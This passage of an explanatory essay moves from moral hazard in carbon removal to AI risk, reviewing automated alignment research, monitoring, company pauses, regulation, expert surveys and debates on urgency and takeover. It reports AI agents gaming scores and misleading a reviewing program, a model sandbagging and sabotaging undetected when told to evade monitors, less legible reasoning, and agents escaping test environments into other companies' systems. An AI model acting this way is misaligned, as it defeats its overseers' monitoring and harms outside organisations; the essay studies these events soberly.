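A simplified carbon budget shows why relying on removals is risky. Suppose the world can emit another 800 billion tonnes of CO₂ and still meet its target. It emits 40 billion tonnes a year now, and emissions fall in a straight line to zero. Total emissions are then half of 40 billion tonnes multiplied by the number of years, so the world has 40 years to reach zero. If planners expect to remove 400 billion tonnes later, they can emit 1,200 billion and take 60 years. But suppose they learn after 20 years that the removals will not happen:

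| Billion tonnes of CO₂, unless stated | Not counting on removals | Counting on 400 billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Planned time to reach zero | 40 years | 60 years |
| Reduction in emissions each year | 1 | 0.67 |
| Emissions after 20 years | 20 a year | 26.7 a year |
| Budget left after 20 years | 200 | 133 |
| Time left to reach zero | 20 years | 10 years |

Planners who counted on removals must now do in ten years what they had meant to do in 40, so emissions have to fall four times as fast as before. If they find out after 26 years, they have already used up the budget. If they keep to the slow path anyway, they exceed the budget by 400 billion tonnes, which adds about 0.2°C by UNEP's estimate of 0.1°C for every 200 billion. (The 800 billion tonnes is the budget that Grant et al. used for 1.75°C, counted from 2018. The world has since emitted more than 300 billion tonnes of it, so the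 real position is worse.)

Grant et al. found that a 20% chance that carbon removal fails justifies cutting emissions in 2030 by a further 3 to 17 billion tonnes. Counting on only 80% of the planned removals would not solve the problem, because in this model either all of them arrive or none do. If the world cuts emissions slowly in the 2020s and the removals then fail, the 1.75°C target cannot be met in the model. Grant et al. also simulated a world in which people expect large removals within ten years, decade after decade, but never get them. Warming then exceeds the temperature goals by 0.2 to 0.3°C.

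Large removals are far from certain. Edwards and colleagues found that countries' pledges would bring removals to 3.6 billion tonnes a year by 2050, while the most ambitious scenarios for 1.5°C need about 8.75 billion. At that higher rate, removing the 400 billion tonnes in the example would still take about 46 years. Companies have announced plans for more than 5 billion tonnes a year by 2050, but Edwards and colleagues consider these plans hardly credible. In recent years, developers of the newer methods have built only 20% of the capacity they planned.

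### When substitution is a mistake

Reducing one effort because another works can be sensible. For example, a country that has vaccinated most of its people against COVID-19 could reasonably lift restrictions. Grant et al. estimate that limiting warming to 1.75°C costs about 1% of GDP over the century with carbon removal and 3% without it. If removal were certain to work, refusing to plan on it would waste a lot of money. Some emissions, such as those from aviation, may also be so hard to eliminate that removing the same amount of CO₂ is the better choice.

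Hartzmark and Shue make a similar case for solar geoengineering. In their main scenario, it leaves people better off even with a 0.5% chance each year that it stops for good, which adds up to a 39% chance of a termination shock over a century of use. This advantage can disappear if a shutdown is much more likely and does serious damage even at moderate levels of CO₂. Geoengineering also changes the case for cutting emissions over time. At first it makes an extra tonne of CO₂ less harmful, but once enough has built up, each extra tonne does more harm than it would without geoengineering, because it would make the shock worse.

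Cutting emissions less is a mistake when people treat an uncertain replacement, such as future carbon removal, as guaranteed. It can also be a mistake when the replacement is certain but will arrive late. Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* explains that once warming passes 1.5°C, only large-scale removal can bring it back down. But removal can't undo the deaths and damage that happen in the meantime, and it may not restore an ice sheet that has started to collapse.

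Carbon storage that can be reversed is a poor substitute for cutting fossil emissions. Burning coal releases carbon that had been underground for millions of years, while a forest planted to compensate may burn down within decades. Carbon Gap, a group that campaigns for carbon removal, recommends a like-for-like rule, under which only permanent storage can cancel out fossil emissions. Governments could also set separate targets for cuts and removals, so that success with one would not excuse failure with the other. Grant et al. estimate that treating removals as an addition to emissions cuts could remove up to 700–800 billion more tonnes of CO₂ from the air by 2100 and reduce warming by up to 0.5°C.

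Some critics would even discourage research on these technologies, but research can also dispel false hope. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* gives the example of fertilising the ocean with iron so that plankton absorb more CO₂. Opponents feared that field trials would create moral hazard. Instead, more than a dozen trials cast doubt on how well the method worked, and policymakers turned to other forms of removal.

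Optimism about emissions cuts can also create a moral hazard. *Optimism and prudence in geoengineering governance*, an essay by the governance initiative C2G2, describes people who avoided discussing geoengineering because doing so felt like admitting that cuts would fail. If cuts do fall short, a desperate country might start spraying aerosols with no international rules in place. The essay compares planning for that possibility to buying health insurance for a child, which parents do without expecting the child to fall ill or taking less care of the child's health.

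## AI risk: evidence on whether it can be reduced

Companies are still building the advanced AI systems that worry people most. In principle, this makes the danger easier to avoid, because nobody has to release them, but it is also harder to study, because nobody can test them yet.

People may misuse AI to develop weapons or attack computer networks. Developers may lose control of a system that pursues goals they did not intend. Competition makes both more likely, because companies and countries that fear falling behind may release systems before they are safe.

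Nobody knows when AI will be capable of causing a catastrophe, whereas astronomers can predict when an asteroid they have tracked will arrive. Some AI failures might also be impossible to correct. Governments had time to tighten the Montreal Protocol's weak initial targets, but developers might not be able to fix a system that can resist being switched off. This worry applies mainly to loss of control, since people could still learn from most cases of misuse.

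### Automated repairs to known faults

Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what its developers intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents did some of this work. The experiment covered ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, testing them on a small AI model and sharing their results.

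The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 60% to 90% on a benchmark has closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps would score 43%, compared with 63% on an ordinary average, so an agent could not do well by neglecting a hard test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

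According to Anthropic, where part of the team worked, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For deception, the agents' best method closed 85%, which was only 20% better than the best human method. Anthropic contrasts the 85% with 20% for experienced human researchers, but that second figure is an average of six people's proposals. The 28 researchers in the study had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents' main advantage may therefore be that they can keep trying for about $4 an hour.

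The improvements carried over to other tests fairly well. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method beat the original model on all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all the simulated conversations where an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so they seem to have needed several different tests to learn anything general.

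Most of these models were tiny by 2026 standards. A more realistic trial used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive, but the agents were optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the two models were close in ability. Nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

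The team first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which describes the evidence more fairly.

### What the tests may miss

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, explains why success with these failures may not extend to the hardest part of the problem. Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear standards of success. Deciding whether a powerful AI system is safe to release has no such standard, and human judgement about tasks of this kind is systematically flawed. Developers can't test the system by giving it a chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect tests and judge what the results imply.

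Combining those tests is also difficult. Suppose three safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 1 in 1,000. If they tend to miss the same systems, it could be as high as 1 in 10. AI systems doing research are especially likely to make the same mistakes if they run on the same model. And because developers train models to win human approval, the remaining errors tend to be ones that human reviewers don't notice.

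Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 both as the researcher and as the monitor that looked for cheating. The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals. None of the cheating attempts produced a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's cheating still tends to show up in its written reasoning.

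Developers may not be able to rely on monitoring for long. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra has more control over what it writes while reasoning and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and some of its sabotage also went undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text.

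In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned, which may well be true, but few flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour if a model reveals less in its reasoning.

According to Fortune (2026), safety experts also worried about Astra's design, which uses looped Transformers, a method that lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. They were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and extending it until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

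Failures also happened outside simulations in 2026, when AI agents from several developers left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into another company's platform. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen says that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that her officials learned of some cases from the press.

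These incidents are strong evidence that developers don't yet reliably control their agents, but weaker evidence about whether reliable control is possible, because developers discovered the problems and could work on them. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. Developers can learn from failures as long as someone notices them and the damage is limited.

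### Restraint by companies and governments

Developers can also reduce the risk by building more slowly or not releasing what they have built. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October with stronger defences. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

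On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards first. He said no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to work such as security and monitoring, while its smaller research projects continued. It could afford to wait because it had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days earlier.

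These cases show that companies can hold back even when it costs them money. But OpenAI's pause lasted less than a month, the shelved release affected one model, and Anthropic can end its delay when it chooses. We therefore can't conclude from them that a company would hold back for years while its rivals continued.

Anthropic's policy gives some reason to doubt that it would pause development. In February 2026 the company removed an earlier commitment to do so if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The later delay shows that the company could still hold back without the commitment, but outsiders now have to trust its judgement each time.

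In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They said that ways of slowing down together did not yet exist, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September. Amodei has since called for federal laws that would require independent tests and let a regulator block dangerous models. Leading companies may gain from rules that burden smaller rivals, so their delays are better evidence of sincerity than their support for regulation.

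The US government has so far preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and assign oversight to a board committee. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, and does not specify what auditors must test.

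In December the signatories of the AI accord agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord shows that rivals will accept outside scrutiny when all of them face it. It gives little evidence of whether they would accept limits on what they build, because it doesn't include any.

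Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The power to close a large market resembles the trade restrictions that led countries to join the Montreal Protocol. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their safety practices, and in November it sent both companies specific questions about the incidents. Virkkunen said such requests are always the first step and that formal investigations could follow.

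Some lawyers argue that the law covers only models already on the market, whereas the incidents involved models in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If courts accept that interpretation, regulators could act after an escape but might have little power to prevent one.

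### What experts expect from mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, conducted between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Each expert estimated how severe the harm from risks within their expertise would be over the next five years. The worst category, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or equally serious damage to rights or democracy.

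The experts considered two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The average estimates for five of the risks were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Approximate proportional fall |
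|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

On average, the experts thought that fairly ordinary measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 8 percentage points, or almost half. But in their estimates, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

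Saeri and colleagues warn against treating these differences as measures of tractability. A risk may have fallen further because experts thought it easier to reduce, because work on it was already under way, or because a higher starting figure left more room to fall. The survey can't separate these explanations. Experts also had to imagine for themselves what the pragmatic measures would be, and they weren't asked which measures would work.

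Competitive dynamics and concentration of power started at similar levels, but the first fell by almost 10 points and the second by 7, so the starting figure does not fully explain the size of the drop. The experts may have thought that rules could restrain competition more easily than redistribute power. However, the starting estimates have wide margins of error, and different experts answered for different risks, so the difference could be noise.

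The figures are high partly because the threshold for catastrophe is fairly low. A $100 billion loss counts, though it would be far less severe than human extinction. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. People who study AI risks and volunteer for a survey about them may also be unusually worried.

The second scenario assumes that governments and organisations make the effort. In the nuclear survey, experts thought six measures could halve the risk but doubted that governments would adopt them. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about adoption, so their results can't show how much the risk is likely to fall.

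An earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), asked 76 experts about 27 specific measures. At least 91% considered each one technically feasible. Depending on the type of risk, 70% to 91% agreed that sharing reports of safety incidents would effectively reduce it, and 62% to 87% said the same of independent audits before release. The EU has begun to adopt measures these experts favoured, and now requires incident reports and outside testing.

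This survey shows that people who study the problem think there are still things to try, but not how much any measure would help. Uuk and colleagues asked participants to make the generous assumption that the law would require each measure and competent regulators would oversee it. Only 8% of participants worked in industry, and the survey predates the agents that escaped in 2026.

### Will there be a second attempt?

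Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest case against relying on technical work. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that present methods cannot make a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) safe. Developers shape an AI's goals indirectly, by adjusting billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and nobody can reliably read what goals have formed inside it.

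Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but supply no energy. A superintelligence might similarly pursue something that coincided with good behaviour in training but has little to do with human welfare. It would have reasons to take resources that people need and to stop people from interfering, and it would be capable enough to succeed.

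Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't make superintelligence safe by learning from failures, as engineers usually do with dangerous technology. Developers can only practise on systems too weak to overpower humanity. The first system strong enough to do so would also be the first real test of their methods, and nobody could try again if those methods failed. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can reduce the risk by not building superintelligence, rather than by improving present methods, so they want governments to ban its development worldwide.

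The first part of this argument is well supported. Nobody knows how to read a model's goals reliably, and the agents that trained models on a single benchmark produced improvements that didn't generalise. But showing that training could produce the wrong goals doesn't show that it almost certainly will, or that a system would pursue those goals single-mindedly enough to take over. The point about second attempts is harder to answer. Bowkis and colleagues make a milder version without assuming that any AI is plotting against its developers.

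Researchers who expect iterative work to suffice answer that the change can happen gradually. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed in 2022 building AI systems that can help with alignment research and using them to align their successors. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, faults should appear early, while they are still fairly harmless. Checking a solution is also often easier than finding one. Claude Sonnet 5's work on the early version of Opus 4.8 is a small trial of this plan.

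Suppose each handover to a new generation of AI has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault. Over ten handovers, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If researchers find and repair four out of five faults in time, the chance that a handover leaves a fault in place falls to 1%, and the chance over ten handovers falls to about 10%. The plan therefore depends heavily on how many faults researchers catch. Bowkis and colleagues fear that researchers will miss many of the most important ones, because the AI doing the research may make mistakes that people can't recognise.

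The two camps disagree mainly about whether the faults of weaker systems resemble those of systems strong enough to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that a capable system with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it could win, so earlier tests would look reassuring. Supporters of iteration can reply that today's agents misbehave long before they could win, which gives developers plenty to learn from. The results from 2026 support iteration on known faults. But they provide very little evidence about the step to systems strong enough to take over, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider fatal, because no existing system has reached that point.

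### Is AI outside the usual range?

Kwa's exceptions provide a way to test the claim that work on loss of control is hopeless. Aligning a superintelligence is physically possible, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people could do it in principle, but not with present methods and no room for error.

The lack of a plan of attack is a more plausible exception. Bowkis and colleagues report minimal progress on training AI to do tasks that people can't judge reliably, but they name two approaches: training AI on tasks people can check and predicting how it will behave on the rest, and splitting hard judgements into easier ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described using AI agents to research how to supervise systems smarter than people. These approaches may fail, but they give researchers a way to begin, which Hamming thought was missing for time travel.

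Returns on this work may also be far from logarithmic. If only a complete solution counts, and it has to arrive before a deadline, then doubling the budget could achieve nothing, like the small sums for vaccines in early 2020. But nobody knows how much work a solution requires, so each doubling might still have a similar chance of being enough. A lack of time is harder to overcome than a lack of money. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. The researchers expect some harder failures to appear only when an AI has worked for days, so alignment research may fall behind capabilities research, which gets faster feedback. In that case extra money would be a poor substitute for extra time, and delays by developers would make alignment research more valuable.

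Misuse and competition fit the exceptions much less well. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly better than its predecessor at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. Astra is also the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of its scale for cyber capabilities, so the safeguards have to contain more dangerous capabilities. But developers know how to test and improve them. The tools for restraining competition, such as audits and market restrictions, are familiar from other industries. The main doubt about these tools is whether governments will use them firmly enough and whether enough countries will join.

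## AI risk: what optimists and pessimists conclude about urgency

People who follow AI closely know about the same experiments and incidents, but they disagree about how quickly anyone needs to act. Knowing whether someone is an optimist doesn't tell us which side they are on. Some optimists want to slow AI development down and others want to speed it up, while some pessimists campaign for a ban and others think nobody can stop the race. Four simplified positions, with invented percentages, show how this can happen:

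| Position | Chance of disaster without a slowdown | Chance with a slowdown | Could people bring one about? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist against restriction | 1% | 1% | Perhaps | Build quickly |
| Optimist who wants to slow down | 20% | 3% | Yes, with work | Slow down now |
| Pessimist who wants a halt | 90% | 30% | Yes, with work | Halt now |
| Resigned pessimist | 90% | 30% | No | Don't bother |

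The optimist who wants to slow AI development and the pessimist who wants to halt it both want action now, though the pessimist thinks the danger is more than four times as great. The two pessimists agree about the danger and differ only about politics.

### Optimists who disagree about speed

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He clearly saw building AI as urgent, arguing that slowing it will cause deaths and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" as one name for what he saw as a long campaign to demoralise society about technology.

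If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, delaying it by a year would mean a million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 in 8,000. Andreessen did not estimate the benefits of a delay, so his manifesto can't show that it would do more harm than good.

In *AI is easy to control*, an essay from November 2023, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argued that most children turn out reasonably well even though parents can shape their brains only from outside, whereas developers can read and adjust every number in a neural network. They also expected AI to learn human values early in training, before it could deceive anyone, because human writing is full of moral judgements. Two months earlier, Belrose had argued that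 a pause in AI development would probably backfire, partly because alignment researchers need capable models to learn from.

But people can read every number in a network without knowing what the numbers do. The agents that escaped from their tests in 2026 came nowhere near taking over, so their escapes don't refute the 1% estimate, but do suggest that control is harder than the essay's title implies.

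In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also holds that researchers learn more from capable models, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology in bacteria. The models of 2026 can teach researchers a great deal, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants that time now because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

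Amodei is about as hopeful as Andreessen about what AI could do. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risks of building AI are not fixed and that the right choices can make them "very small". This conditional optimism leads to urgency because people have to make those choices before AI becomes much more capable.

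The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July 2026 asked governments only to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Someone could sign without being hopeful about AI, but would have little reason to sign unless they thought coordination was possible. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

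### Pessimists who want a halt, and those who have given up

Many people besides Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban on superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The statement received more than 50,000 signatures, according to AI Safety Newsletter.

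*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) is a pessimist's reply to Amodei on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, not one or two. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing down for long enough probably requires an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If China refused, he would have the companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

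Lifland's group also modelled how much Anthropic's voluntary measures would delay AI progress. Delaying the initial training of one model by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build its successors. If it continued this practice, the group predicts that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay these milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates have wide margins of error, but they show that people who agree on the urgency of slowing down can still disagree enormously about how much is enough.

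Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought even Amodei's plan was politically hopeless. President Trump had rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* had called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. "So I guess it ain't happening," Alberto concluded. That was a reasonable forecast, but by November Amodei could point to steps by the White House towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline makes later agreements a little easier, though it does not slow anyone down.

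The case for resignation usually rests on the dilemma that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. A company gains by carrying on if its rivals slow down, and loses by slowing down if they carry on, so each carries on even if all of them would prefer a slower race. No company can stop the race alone, but they might be able to stop it together, because an agreement with inspections and penalties would change what each gains by continuing. The employees who signed the letter accepted that companies face this dilemma and concluded that somebody should start work on such an agreement.

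People resigned to the race also overlook that its speed matters, not just whether it stops. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more capable one replaces it.

### Advice for people who expect to fail

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that his institute, MIRI, had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The title was a joke, but he meant most of the rest. He thought humanity would almost certainly fail to align superintelligence. He advised people who agreed to keep working anyway, and to judge their work by how much it improved humanity's chances, not by whether humanity survived.

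He proposed measuring dignity in log odds. If *p* is the chance of survival, the odds are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds is worth one bit. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* quotes his example of a project that doubles the chance of survival from about 0% to still about 0%, which earns one bit. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit, as does raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second change adds about 170 times as much to the chance of survival.

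This scale doesn't change which project is best for someone facing a single risk, because the project that raises the odds most also raises the probability most. It only makes small gains look less pointless. But it could mislead someone choosing between causes, by making a tiny improvement in a nearly hopeless cause look as valuable as a large improvement in another.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* gives a psychological reason for using such a scale. People who think nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing, instead of doing whatever has the best chance. Aiming for dignity gives them a goal they can reach.

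Yudkowsky also warned against staying motivated by assuming that something convenient is true because all is lost otherwise. A researcher might assume in turn that AI will improve slowly, companies will cooperate, a particular training method will work, and there will be time to check it. If each assumption has an independent 30% chance of being true, a plan that needs all four is useless more than 99% of the time. Someone who has stopped thinking about the real situation may also miss an unexpected opportunity. Yudkowsky did not think that despair justified unethical schemes either, which he expected to fail and do further harm.

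In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. But he thought "dying with dignity" was the wrong attitude for this because he found it demotivating and depressing. He preferred the approach of a losing card player who works out which cards could still win the game and plays as though one of them will come. This is more cheerful, but it is close to the habit Yudkowsky was warning against. The analogy is also imperfect, because a card player knows how many winning cards are left in the deck and nobody knows the equivalent for AI.

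Some readers said the post had persuaded them to work on alignment, while others said it had badly upset them. Comments like these can't show which reaction was more common. MIRI kept working, and in 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research.

Others thought Yudkowsky had overstated the case. In 2021 his colleague Rob Bensinger asked people working on long-term AI risk to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that does not do what its developers want. The median of 44 answers was about 30%. The five respondents from MIRI gave answers between 66% and 98%. If the median is closer to the truth, survival is more likely than not, and advice written for people facing near-certain defeat could needlessly discourage recruits.

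### Could safety work lead to larger disasters?

There is a stranger argument for pessimism, in which safety work itself makes things worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Without it she will break a few bones, and with it she may die, so it would be wrong to give it to her. The argument about AI has four premises:

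- A safety failure will certainly happen at some point.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety work raises the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that people should not do AI safety work. They offer it as a puzzle, and ask people who dislike the conclusion to say which premise they reject. They define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to safety measures in general, since sterilising surgical instruments does not make them more dangerous.

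An optimist could argue that safety may improve faster than the danger grows, so failure is not certain. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment. Safety becomes much harder to improve as it nears perfection, while causing damage takes no precision. And even if AI helped safety keep pace on average, random fluctuations would sometimes put the danger ahead.

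Others might accept that a failure will come and try to limit the damage, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same obstacles apply and that some damage, such as deaths, can't be undone. They concede that adding handles to the rock might be worthwhile, because handles make a fall less likely and let a falling climber slow herself down.

Another reply is that people may learn from the first failure, so we should also consider what happens after it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb end worse, they make every climb end worse. They are less sure how to answer someone who expects a catastrophe anyway and wants to prevent smaller disasters before it. Their main worry about that position is that AI that seems safe will attract more funding and make the catastrophe come sooner.

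The argument depends mostly on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose that failure without safety work would do harm *D*, and that failure with it would do greater harm *H* but happen only with probability *q*. Safety work is then worthwhile whenever *q* × *H* is less than *D*. For example, if the later failure would be five times as bad, safety work reduces expected harm as long as it brings the chance of failure below 20%.

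Even a small risk can make failure nearly certain over a long enough period. A constant risk of 1% a year amounts to an 87% chance of failure over 200 years. But if the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the total chance of failure never exceeds about 18%. The premise that failure is nearly certain in the long run therefore depends on whether safety knowledge accumulates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models AI development on the assumption that what researchers learn lowers the hazard of every later system. The obstacles that Cappelen and colleagues describe are reasons to doubt that the risk will fall this fast, but they don't rule it out.

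The low threshold for failure is also a problem. It is plausible that AI will one day cause 10,000 deaths, but humanity would survive that and could change course. The answer about repeated climbs assumes that a fall doesn't change how people climb next time, but the attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei to slow down even though it killed nobody.

The premise that safety work leads to more powerful AI is true of some safety work. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that some safety benchmarks closely track general capability, so research that appears to make AI safer may mostly make it more capable. Amodei says a safety-minded company can influence its rivals more when it leads, but admits that leading also accelerates the whole field. As with moral hazard, though, a safety measure only does net harm if it adds more danger than it removes. Some measures, such as a ban or a rule that blocks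 dangerous models, limit how powerful AI becomes. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that their argument might support banning some research or restricting hardware, so even this very pessimistic argument can be a reason for urgency.

### What AI messages do to the public

Critics often say that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from harms it is already causing, such as discrimination by biased systems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Every group was much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

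This is good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't reduce concern about another. It is weaker evidence about lawmakers and journalists, who have limited time and may have to choose which danger to work on. It also measures concern, which people can feel without acting.

The headlines about AI's benefits were hopeful, but someone can believe AI will cure diseases and still think nobody can control it. To test hope better, researchers could describe the same danger to everyone and vary only whether it seems solvable. Some participants could also read about people they could join in working on the problem, since that seemed to help in the climate experiments.

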